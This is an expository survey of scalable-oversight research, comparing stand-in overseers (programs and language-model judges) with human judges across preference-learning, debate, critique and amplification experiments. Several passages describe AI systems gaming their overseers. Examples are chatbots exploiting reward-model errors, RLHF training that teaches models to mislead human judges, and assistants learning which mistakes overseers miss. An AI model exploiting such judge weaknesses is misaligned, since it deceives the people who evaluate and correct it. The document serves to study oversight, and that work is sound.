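In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated annotators to replace the crowdworkers who compare two chatbot replies and choose the better one. They wanted to know whether research with simulated annotators would lead to the same conclusions as research with people. A single prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to do very well. With one such prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another crowdworker.

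But the single prompt did not reproduce an effect that appeared with people. When developers train a chatbot to earn a high score from a reward network, people at first prefer its replies more and more often. After a point the score keeps rising but people like the replies less, because the chatbot has learned to exploit errors in the network. Dubois and colleagues saw this overoptimization when the network learned from crowdworkers, but not when it learned from the single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer. The prompt also made choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 replies look much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. That comparison strongly disagreed with the human results.

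The researchers made the annotators less consistent in two ways:

1. They replaced the single prompt with 13 annotators, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The annotators had different instructions, examples and formats.
2. They reversed a quarter of the choices at random. In practice they replaced half of the choices with coin tosses, which come out wrong half the time.

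Overoptimization then appeared in the simulation as well. It was strongest with both changes, but also seemed to appear with the random reversals alone. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others from the same source. They also trained chatbots with PPO and had people compare the replies with Davinci003's:

| Source of the preferences | Judgments that differ from the majority | Overoptimization | How often people preferred the trained chatbot |
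|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| 13 annotators with random reversals | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No | 50% |

Before this training, people had preferred the chatbot 44 percent of the time. The more realistic annotators therefore made it no better, while the unrealistically consistent GPT-4 prompt improved it. Dubois and colleagues call this a tradeoff between faithfulness and performance. The inconsistent annotators suit a researcher who wants to know what would happen with people, while the consistent one suits a developer who wants a model as the permanent overseer. Agreement with the human majority doesn't distinguish the two uses, because a good judge would give the most typical answer to every question, but no individual person does.

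The simulation ranked the training methods much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the chatbots that the researchers had not trained. It was less accurate about some individual chatbots. Simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's replies to Davinci003's 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people. For ChatGPT's replies, the figures were 61 and 53 percent. Most of the simulated annotators ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so they may have favoured replies that resembled their own, as the judges studied by Goel and colleagues did.

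The crowdworkers in the comparison were also more uniform than people in general. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a qualifying test and hired the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' own choices. They later dropped one of the 16 and removed that person's data for agreeing with GPT-4 only about half the time. Both steps probably made the crowdworkers look more like the simulation. Even so, the added noise made the simulation noisier than the crowdworkers, at 43 percent against 35.

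The researchers could tell that their simulated annotators lacked noise only because they had already trained chatbots on real human choices. The annotators later reproduced the overoptimization seen with those choices, on simple requests and with chatbots built from one small model. This is weaker evidence that they would predict an effect nobody has yet looked for in people. The annotators also relied on models much more capable than the chatbot in training, and an overseer of the most advanced systems would not have such models.

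### Which human failures a stand-in can imitate

Added noise can imitate mistakes that vary from one moment to the next, which is roughly the kind Ought's participants made when they clicked the wrong answer or gave very different estimates for the same step. Reversing choices at a fixed rate is still a crude imitation, because people presumably disagree more about close calls. In *AlpacaFarm*, about 18 percent of the crowdworkers' choices were for a reply they considered only slightly better. A simulated teacher that errs mostly on close comparisons, like the noisy one in *B-Pref*, is probably more realistic than one that reverses every tenth choice. But its error rate doesn't fall with practice or rise with fatigue unless someone programs it to.

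Language models reproduce some errors that people share, apparently because they learned them from human data. Crowdworkers preferred the longer reply 62 percent of the time and simulated annotators 64 percent. They preferred replies with lists 69 and 63 percent of the time, respectively. Two of the 13 simulated annotators had instructions about length, but one was told to prefer long replies and the other short ones. The preference for length carried over into training. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of 16 replies, the average length rose from 278 to 570 characters. Random reversals would not have lengthened the replies, since they favour no particular kind.

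Simulated annotators can match people on length and lists and still differ from them in other ways. Even when Dubois and colleagues compared the majority vote of four simulated annotators with that of four people, the two differed on 35 to 38 percent of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise that remains because each vote had only four voters, but some may come from errors that the models share with one another and not with people.

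Errors caused by missing context may not need to be imitated, because a model that receives only one passage of a book can misread it for the same reason a person would. GPT-3 did this with *Pride and Prejudice*. The experimenter has to make sure the model doesn't already know the book from its training.

There is much less evidence about failures specific to splitting tasks. The teachers in *B-Pref* and the annotators in *AlpacaFarm* only compared finished behaviour or replies, so they could not choose a bad subquestion. Ought had little success training GPT-2 on human splits, and it aimed to copy good splits, not typical mistakes. To imitate poor splitting, researchers would need records of how people split tasks badly and a test of whether the stand-in makes the same errors on new tasks. They would need similar records and tests to imitate groups that have not yet agreed on how to share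 time or when to return a question unanswered.

Researchers can program a stand-in to skip a check, but only a check they have thought of. Suppose someone removes the 2018 shortest-path program's check for a link from x to the point X suggests. In the earlier example with points a, b and c, X might wrongly suggest c, which has no link from x. The program would accept c, find that it is one link from y, and return 2. Because 2 is the correct distance, a test that marks only final answers would miss the fault. The researcher who removed the check would know where to look for the fault, whereas Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence that nobody had listed in advance.

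Scripted faults also don't depend on how persuasive the assistant is. A teacher that reverses 10 percent of its choices does so whether the robot walks well or has only learned to look as if it does. People may make more mistakes as an assistant is trained for their approval, because it can find arguments and styles that mislead them, as dishonest debaters did in the physics experiments. A training run with fixed random noise can show how well a method tolerates a given error rate, but not how far training would raise that rate with a human overseer.

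## Do results change when people replace the stand-in?

A few studies have run nearly the same procedure with a stand-in overseer and with people. They come from preference learning, from debate, and from critique, where a judge reads other judges' assessments. None is an amplification experiment, but as in amplification, someone with limited time or knowledge has to judge work by a system that may know more. Preference learning also trains a system on the judgments, and critique builds later judgments on earlier ones. But nobody in these studies had to split a task into parts for copies of an assistant to solve, so the results provide evidence about judging and combining answers, and almost none about choosing subquestions.

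Replacing the stand-in with people can change how high the scores are, how the methods rank, or both. Suppose method A scores 70 percent and method B scores 60 percent with a model as judge. If they score 80 and 70 with people, both scores are higher but A still leads by 10 points. If they score 70 and 75, B is better, and a researcher who relied on the model would have picked the wrong method.

### Where people taught worse than a program, and where they taught better

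In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. As in *B-Pref*, the reward came from a judge's choices between short clips, here one to two seconds long. In one version, the judges were mostly contractors, who were given a one- or two-sentence task description and took three to five seconds per choice. In the other, a program always picked the clip that had earned more of the task's true reward.

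People usually did a little worse than the program. On the robotics tasks, their choices typically ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human choices gave results similar to or slightly worse than 5,500 of the program's, and often about as good as 3,300 of the program's. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because people made errors, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and they worked at an uneven pace. An uneven pace could hurt results even when people judge well, because a burst of answers may all concern the same few situations, whereas a program answers as soon as the system asks.

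With human feedback, the player never got past the first level of the game Qbert. The researchers think this is because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. This didn't affect the program, which looked up the reward instead of interpreting the clip.

On the driving game Enduro, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the program. The player has to pass other cars, which it rarely manages by trying random moves, so at first it learns little from the game's real score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the player trained on their feedback did better than one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm.

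People also did much better than the stand-in on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, partly because the researchers had told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The task's true reward already included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful than the human choices. A program with a better bonus might have matched the people. Enduro is therefore stronger evidence that people can supply something a stand-in's designer left out.

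Each human result came from a single run, while the program's results were averages of three or five runs, so some of the smaller differences could be luck. Repeating the human runs would not have been very expensive. The researchers estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) made a similar comparison on five Atari games, with 2,000 choices per game, and reports that crowdworkers' choices consistently led to better play than a program's. In Breakout, the average score was 33.5 with crowdworkers' choices and 3.0 with the program's. In Boxing and Enduro, the difference was about two points, well within the variation between runs. *Uni-RLHF* suggests that people notice details of play that a simple sum of rewards misses. That may be right for Breakout, but the program's poor result there depends on the set-up,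 since program-made choices led to scores of 20 to 50 in the 2017 experiments.

These programs reported the true reward without error, but training with their feedback didn't always give the best results. People may therefore do better than an overseer that never makes a mistake by its own measure.

### How much does debate help?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) contains the most closely matched comparison of human and model judges. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotes were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single copy argues for an assigned answer, which is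 wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. They also measured how well judges did without help.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus no help | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 28 points | 22 points |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 28 points | 10 points |

People did better than the model in every column, but the order of the methods stayed the same. Debate improved on no help by the same amount for both. Debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large with the model, because consultancy helped the model so little.

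Results with the model overstated debate's advantage over consultancy in percentage points, but only slightly as a proportion of errors. Moving from consultancy to debate reduced the model's error rate from 46 to 24 percent and people's from 22 to 12 percent, so it removed a little under half of the errors in both cases. People could have matched the model's 22-point reduction only by making no errors at all in debate.

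The equal gains over no help are approximate, because people's score without help came from a separate experiment with 24 questions, while their consultancy and debate scores came from 47. The 21 human judges were also unusually good. The researchers had selected them from 30 recruits for agreeing with one another and explaining their choices well, and had given them five weeks of earlier batches to work on.

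Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 74 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same problem in earlier human consultancies, where many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. After debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, which contributed to 67 percent of the wrong verdicts. The judge's inattention contributed to 25 percent. With people as judges, the model debaters were therefore the main source of error, and people might judge more than 88 percent of cases correctly with better debaters.

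Changing the debaters can even change whether debate works. According to Kenton and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped human judges when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. So a stand-in elsewhere in an experiment can make the result misleading even when the judges are human.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued the claims. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was the judge, its accuracy after debate was almost the same as people's, at 70.7 percent, but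 19 points higher than after consultancy. This gap was the largest for any judge in the study and nearly twice the gap for people. Using Qwen as the judge therefore exaggerated the advantage of debate, whether measured in percentage points or in errors. Qwen made about 39 percent fewer errors after debate than after consultancy, while people made about 25 percent fewer.

In both studies, debate beat consultancy with people as well as with models. Kenton and colleagues found the same order on all nine of their tasks using only model judges, and these two studies make it more likely that their result would hold for people. But consultancy is fairly easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is not much help.

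In a harder test, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters and compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. The result depended on the judge model. Debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

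People might respond differently from language models. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers have mostly trained these models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. They also found that asking judges to reason step by step either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because the weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better arguments from the debaters. Neither paired study can settle whether people share this weakness, because the debaters had source material that the judges lacked.

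### Accurate judges and humanlike judges

A model can be as accurate as people while making different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched each human participant's age, gender, education, type of home area, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and compared the results with those of GPT-4o without a persona.

| Judge, after debate | Correct | Agreement with the human judge |
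|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | – |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 77.3% or 78.5% | 66.1% |

(The higher figure is for debaters who knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it.)

Personas made the model more accurate, but it didn't agree with people any more often, and the overlap in their mistakes seems to have shrunk. Two judges who are right 70.1 and 69.8 percent of the time would agree on 58 percent of yes-or-no claims if their errors were independent. The plain model agreed with people on 67.9 percent, which gives an error consistency of about 0.24, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The same calculation gives about 0.12 or 0.13 for the model with personas. These estimates are rough because they assume that the published accuracy and agreement figures cover the same claims.

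In consultancy, personas did make the model more like people, with agreement rising from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. So whether a persona makes the model a better stand-in depends on the procedure, and accuracy alone wouldn't show whether it does. Rahman and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. High accuracy supports using them as permanent overseers, but not as substitutes for people in an experiment.

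The human results also differed between the two groups. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy was about 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The mainstream group was easier to mislead in consultancy. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, only 39.5 percent of the mainstream judges' final answers were still correct, compared with 60.9 percent of the sceptics'. A researcher who used a single model judge matched to the human average would miss that the choice between debate and consultancy mattered much more for the mainstream group.

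Models can also rank work much as people do while giving it very different marks. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 debate speeches that people had already rated from 1 to 5, with 15 ratings per speech. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did badly. Some larger ones agreed with an individual person more closely than two people agreed with each other. But the stronger models generally gave lower marks than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave speeches written by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

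Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may be more decisive and so exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches. They also point out that each human score averages 15 people, which smooths out individual extremes. Averaging could explain why one harsh model differs from the human score, but not why so many of the strong models are harsh.

A stand-in that marks harshly can still pick the best of several subanswers if it puts them in the right order. But if it has to decide whether a subanswer is good enough to use, it will reject many that a person would accept. The stand-in whose marks are closest to people's may also not be the best at ranking. In the speech study, Llama-3.1-8B agreed better than Llama-3.1-70B with people's individual marks, but the larger model was better at putting the speeches in order.

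People were also underconfident in the debates about stories, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. When the two answers swapped places, the model sometimes reversed its verdict but stayed more than 98 percent confident. This difference in confidence affects any procedure that keeps only confident judgments. When Khan and colleagues dropped human verdicts with less than 75 percent confidence from the debates without judge questions, 65 percent of the questions remained, and people were right on 94 percent of them. Filtering the model's verdicts by confidence was less useful, especially in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate.

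### Combining several judgments

Replacing the stand-in with people can change how much a group of judges gains from voting. Khan and colleagues tested voting with human judges and with GPT-4-Turbo. Voting helped people in every procedure, and in debate it raised their accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by about 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy.

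The likely reason is that verdicts from different people share fewer errors than repeated verdicts from one model, and voting doesn't remove shared errors. An experiment with only the model would have suggested that voting is useless in consultancy, although it worked well for people.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, combined judgments in a way that is closer to amplification, because each judge builds on the work of earlier ones:

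1. Two people answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
2. A critic reads both answers and gives a verdict with reasons. Another critic does the same.
3. A further judge reads the answers and both critiques and gives a new verdict. This is a critique of critiques.

Unlike in amplification, every judge works on the whole question, and it never gets smaller.

With 32 people and five kinds of exam question, accuracy rose at each step. The researchers then replaced the people who wrote the answers and critiques with models from the Qwen2.5 family, on harder questions, and had people judge the results. The models also judged their own work:

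| Who judged whose work | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen 7B judging itself, harder maths | 46.1% | 47.7% | 50.8% |
| People judging Qwen 7B, harder maths | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 72B judging itself, harder maths | 63.3% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| People judging Qwen 72B, harder maths | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |

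On the harder maths, people were almost 20 points worse than the 72B model at answering but 6 or 7 points better at judging its work. They also judged the 7B model's work better than that model did. On an English test, people were about 2 points worse than the 7B model at the first critique and about 2 points better at the next. Wen, Lou and colleagues conclude that current models are notably limited in higher-order critique. A researcher who tested the idea only on models would probably have been disappointed.

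But much of the human gain may come from having several people involved. The researchers checked this by comparing a critique of critiques with a majority vote among simple critiques that took about as much effort. In maths, the critique of critiques scored 90.6 percent and the vote scored 86.6. On Chinese reading, both scored 84.4 percent, and on an English exam they were 0.2 points apart. Each task had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points, and only the difference in maths is more than a question or two. A model that critiques its own answers lacks the different knowledge and mistakes of a second person, which may be why it gained so little.

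Adding another level had opposite effects depending on whether people or models had done the earlier work. Accuracy in maths rose from 90.6 to 93.8 percent when people had written all the answers and critiques. It fell on the harder maths when people judged the models' critiques of critiques, from 70.3 to 65.6 percent with the larger model and from 56.3 to 54.7 percent with the smaller one. The results with models are the closer comparison to iterated amplification, where a model always does the work at the lower levels, though the drops amount to only a few questions.

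### When a system trains for the judge's approval

In the debate and critique experiments, people judged models that had not trained on those people's verdicts. Training on their approval could make them worse judges. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that training a language model for human approval made people more likely to misjudge its answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots.)

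People can approve of more answers after a model is trained, even if the answers are no better. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after training. Before training, people accept 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so they approve of 55 answers and misjudge 15. After training, they accept the same 45 right answers and 22 of the wrong ones, so they approve of 67 and misjudge 27.

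Researchers can detect this kind of problem with a fixed model judge if they have the correct answers. Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. As the consultants won more often, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. The same selection made the judge more accurate in debate, where both sides became more persuasive.

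Kenton and colleagues found a related danger in cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The model judges were about as likely to accept that answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so training a consultant on their verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes.

A model judge can reveal that training is exploiting a weakness in human judges only if the model shares that weakness. Khan and colleagues found signs that different things persuade people and models. They used model judges to rate how persuasive debaters were, on a scale like the one for chess players. Two of the weaker debaters were 139 points apart, yet human judges had very similar results with both. If a system learned to exploit hurried readers, a model judge might make no more mistakes about its answers than before, and the researcher would miss the problem.

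### Changes in level and changes in order

Replacing the stand-in with people changed the scores more often than the ranking of the methods. But most of the studies compared only a few methods, and the most consistent ranking, debate above consultancy, was an easy one to get right. The clearest reversals were on Enduro and in voting after consultancy. *AlpacaFarm* reports another reversal, in which people ranked two training methods in the opposite order from a single GPT-4 prompt.

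| Study | Stand-in | People | Level with people | Order of methods with people | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017: most games and robots | Program that reads the true reward | Mostly contractors | Similar or slightly lower | No clear change | Errors, disagreement, uneven pace, confusing clips |
| The same study: Enduro | The same program | Contractors | Higher | Reversed: learning from choices beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score | People rewarded partial progress |
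| *Uni-RLHF* | Program | Crowdworkers | Much higher in Breakout, about the same in Boxing and Enduro | Not compared | Possibly details that the reward leaves out |
| Khan and colleagues: debate and consultancy | Language model | 21 selected judges | Higher by 12 to 24 points | Same, with a smaller margin | The model gained little from consultancy |
| The same study: voting after consultancy | Repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo | Several different judges | Higher | Reversed: voting helped | Repeated verdicts share errors |
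| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with and without personas; Qwen | 68 people with known beliefs | About the same as plain models, lower than with personas | Same overall, but not clear among sceptics | Different mistakes; prior beliefs |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Qwen models judging themselves | 32 people | Higher in maths, mixed in English | Critique clearly beat answering alone, unlike with the 72B model in maths | A second person has different knowledge and mistakes |
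| Sternlicht and colleagues | 23 language models | 15 raters per speech | Higher marks than from strong models, mainly for machine-made speeches | Speeches in a similar order | Strong models may exaggerate differences in quality |

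## If a method works with a stand-in, what follows for people?

An experiment with a stand-in overseer shows how well a method works with that stand-in. To conclude anything about people, a researcher needs a further premise, which depends on whether the method worked and whether the stand-in does the overseer's job better or worse than a person would.

| Stand-in | Result | Conclusion about people | Premise it needs |
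|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable than a person | Success | The method will work | The method tolerates the extra mistakes people make |
| More reliable than a person | Failure | The method will fail | A better overseer never makes the method do worse |
| Less capable than a person | Success | The method will work | A better overseer never makes the method do worse |
| Less capable than a person | Failure | The method will fail | The stand-in's weakness did not cause the failure |

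The premise that appears twice is called monotonicity. If $q$ measures how good the overseer is and $V(q)$ how well the trained assistant does, monotonicity means that

$$V(q_1) \le V(q_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad q_1 \le q_2.$$

Monotonicity, the assumption that a method that works with one overseer will also work with a better one, doesn't help with the 2018 puzzles, because the overseer there was more reliable than any person. The method could have worked with a perfect program and still fail with an overseer who errs once in twenty decisions. The weak-supervisor experiments of 2023 partly succeeded with a supervisor meant to be worse than a person, so monotonicity would help there. But Burns and colleagues' worry that human errors are easier to copy than a weak model's is a reason to doubt the assumption, since a person could then be a worse teacher than the weak model despite being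 a better judge.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, come close to assuming monotonicity for debate. They suggest that debate helps strong judges reach conclusions they couldn't have reached alone but worsens the biases of weak judges, so it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They call this only an intuition and warn that the threshold could differ widely from one question to the next.

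Even if there is a single threshold, the easiest results to get don't show whether people are above or below it. Suppose a program with an ability of 100 succeeds as judge and a small model with an ability of 40 fails. The threshold is somewhere between 40 and 100, and people probably are too. A failure at 100 or a success at 40 would have been much more informative, because either would probably have shown which side of the threshold people are on.

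### When a better overseer is a worse teacher

Monotonicity does not always hold. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained to get high scores from a reward model, a network that scores answers. They measured the reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, and proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than a very inaccurate one.

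Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose an assistant writes good answers half the time and fair answers the other half, and almost never writes a brilliant or a terrible one. Two judges score its answers out of 100:

| Answer | Judge with perfect accuracy | Judge with poor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 100 | 10 |
| Good | 51 | 80 |
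| Fair | 50 | 20 |
| Terrible | 0 | 90 |

The poor judge puts only one of the six possible pairs in the right order, but that pair, fair and good answers, is the one that matters at this stage. In a simplified model of training, the assistant at first shifts from fair answers to good ones 60 times as fast under the poor judge, because their scores are 60 points apart instead of 1. More training could reverse the result, since the poor judge gives its highest score to terrible answers and the assistant may eventually find them.

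Razin and colleagues state the general result in terms of the variance of the scores across the answers the model currently tends to write. The time needed to improve by a given amount is at least

$$t \ge C \cdot \text{Var}^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the improvement and on details of the model and its training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, they found that a substitute reward could even work better than the true one if it spread the scores out more. They also proved that a reward model can suit one language model and leave another with almost nothing to learn from, so how good a teacher is depends partly on the student.

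The result doesn't apply when the assistant writes many answers and the judge only picks the one with the highest score. In that case, only the ranking of the answers matters, and no judge does better than a perfectly accurate one. The 2018 assistant was trained to copy answers, so in amplification the problem would arise only if a later assistant were trained on scores.

Amplification can break monotonicity in its own way, because a better overseer may split a question into subquestions the assistant can't answer. In the permutation puzzle, a clever overseer would ask how long the loop containing 1 is and then ignore every full trip around it, which makes even enormous powers easy. But the 2018 assistant trained only on questions about powers, so its answer about loop length would be useless. The clever overseer would do worse than the plain program until someone added questions about loops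 to the training.

It is also hard to call a stand-in simply better or worse than a person, because the overseer has four jobs and a stand-in can beat people at one and lose to them at another. The shortest-path program, for example, never skips a check but can't think of a new one. Monotonicity seems safe to assume only when the split, the assistant and the training method stay the same and one overseer simply makes fewer random mistakes than the other. Replacing a program with a person usually changes more than that, which may be why human feedback could beat a program that read off the true reward in the driving game Enduro.

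### Does failure with a perfect overseer rule a method out?

Much of the case for using stand-ins is that researchers can learn from failed training. The puzzles have known answers, so researchers can tell when training has gone wrong. If the overseer never errs, the fault must lie elsewhere, such as in the learning algorithm or the splitting rule. Some of these faults would remain if people replaced the stand-in. If the 2018 assistant had never stabilized because its target kept shifting, a human overseer who also made mistakes would have been unlikely to help.

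A method that fails with a perfect program as overseer might still work with a person. The program is perfect only at applying its rule, and it keeps applying it even when it isn't working, whereas a person might notice and try another. In the earlier example of the large number that may be prime, a program written to request factors would get unreliable answers for as long as it ran. A person who knew the quick test for primes could switch to that test after a few bad results.

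The comparison with supervised learning in the 2018 experiments can show which failures a person might fix. If the assistant can't learn the task even from true answers, no choice of subquestions would help, because subquestions only affect how the system produces its training answers. (An overseer who also changed what counts as an answer, for instance by having the assistant write out its steps, might still make the method work.) If the assistant learns well from true answers but badly through amplification, the problem comes from how questions are split, errors that build up, or training targets that shift, and a different way of splitting questions could help.

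A person can repair only the problems they notice, though. In the permutation puzzle, a wrong answer looks like a right one, so nothing would prompt a person to abandon the halving rule that the program applies. In the shortest-path puzzle, frequent replies of "?" would at least be a warning. A repair made halfway through training also takes time to have any effect, because the human predictor H' has to learn the new rule from fresh transcripts and the assistant has to learn to answer the new subquestions.

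If the method fails with a perfect program, that is strong evidence against it with that split and that assistant. But an experiment with a single fixed rule cannot rule the method out for people, because that would require showing that no split a person could find does better.

### Replacing the machines with people

Irving and Askell proposed the opposite substitution. To study debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge, they would have people play the debaters. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique for testing software, in which a person pretends to be the machine, except that here everyone knows the debaters are people. They proposed this because machine learning in 2019 was too primitive for debates in ordinary language, and because many of the open questions were about how well people judge, whether training helps, and which kinds of question they answer reliably.

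Khan and colleagues showed in experiments that language models can hold a debate, so researchers no longer need human debaters just to run one. They still need human judges to learn how people judge.

Irving and Askell tried two small versions of debate. In one, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters could describe it truthfully or lie, and at the end each could reveal one real pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. But the judge could also have told both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one. A machine might not find this hard, so an honest win could happen because people are bad at lying.

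In the other, experts debated theoretical computer science before a layperson. In an early debate, the judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never learned of and so never corrected. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, judges could ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. Irving and Askell don't present these debates as data, but the debates do show how much a result with people can depend on a detail of the procedure. Using a program as the judge would not have revealed that detail, because a program doesn't misunderstand the question.

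Unlike the fixed overseers in the puzzles, people can also be selected and trained. Irving and Askell cite forecasting research in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training still improved forecasts a year or two later. They hope to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. If this works, an experiment with people picked at random would underestimate the overseers a developer could use.

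They worry most that an experiment will lead researchers to approve a method that doesn't work. They think a failure might be easier to believe than a success, because alignment gets harder as AI systems become more capable. This relies on another monotonicity premise, that a method which fails with one assistant will also fail with a more capable one. The premise is plausible for debate, where a stronger debater may be a more convincing liar, but less so for amplification, where a stronger assistant answers more subquestions correctly and may help an overseer succeed who would otherwise have failed.

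In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) objected more bluntly to leaving people out. She wanted researchers to practise on existing models that know more than their overseers about something, such as medical advice, and wrote that projects without humans probably don't count. She argued that if a model can become superhuman at a task without any human feedback or demonstrations, the task probably isn't "fuzzy" enough to pose the problem. By this argument, the puzzles' known answers are a drawback, though a vaguer task would have made it harder to see whether training was stable.

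### The half that each design tests

The two designs test complementary halves of amplification:

| Design | Overseer | Assistant | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of 2018 | Program | Network in training | Whether a network learns from a target that shifts as the network improves |
| Ought's experiments | People | Other people | Whether people can split and judge work when each sees only a part |
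| The full proposal | People | Network in training | Whether both work when each affects the other |

A method could succeed in both halves and still fail as a whole. Suppose the assistant is bad at questions about maintenance costs early in training. The 2018 program would keep sending it such questions, but a sensible person might stop after three nonsensical answers and estimate the costs by some rougher method. If the developers choose training questions to match what overseers ask, questions about maintenance will become rare, and the assistant will never get good at them. Testing the halves separately would not have revealed this problem, because the program keeps asking and the members of a human team can answer maintenance questions from the start.

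An assistant can also influence its overseers, because training for approval can teach it which mistakes they miss. Human assistants in an hour-long session don't get thousands of rounds to learn this.

Cotra's proposal for near-term work, which she calls sandwiching, uses both real people and a real model, whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. In one of her examples, expert programmers first train a model to write short functions. Then people who can't program try to train it equally well, using whatever help they can devise, such as splitting the problem among many people or having models explain technical terms. The experts' judgments serve as the known answers, so researchers can measure success while still using human overseers. If the overseers split the work and the model trained on the result over several rounds, the experiment would test the interaction that the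 two separate designs leave out. It would cost much more than either, and the tasks could be only as hard as the experts can judge.

### What a failed human experiment shows

Ought's participants finished few of their reading questions and only four of 40 programming problems. Anyone who concludes from this that people can't do the overseer's job has to assume that more time, practice and help would have changed little.

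Time alone makes it doubtful that a method that works with a stand-in would also work with people. Ten people working in 90-second turns have 400 turns in an hour. If every question splits in two, seven rounds of splitting produce 255 questions. With one turn to split each question, one to combine the answers, and one to answer each question at the bottom, the tree takes 382 turns. An eighth round would raise the total to 766, so the group couldn't finish in a one-hour session even if nobody wasted a turn. A trained assistant, by contrast, would answer everything below the first split at once.

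Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, said that its early experiments used participants who knew what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve, and that longer experiments with contractors were planned. The early participants had little practice at the work, so their failures are a poor guide to what an experienced team could do. Even if they had succeeded, contractors without their background might not have. Hubinger similarly argues that amplification only requires the kind of people who would supply the training data to be able to break down hard tasks, not just anyone.

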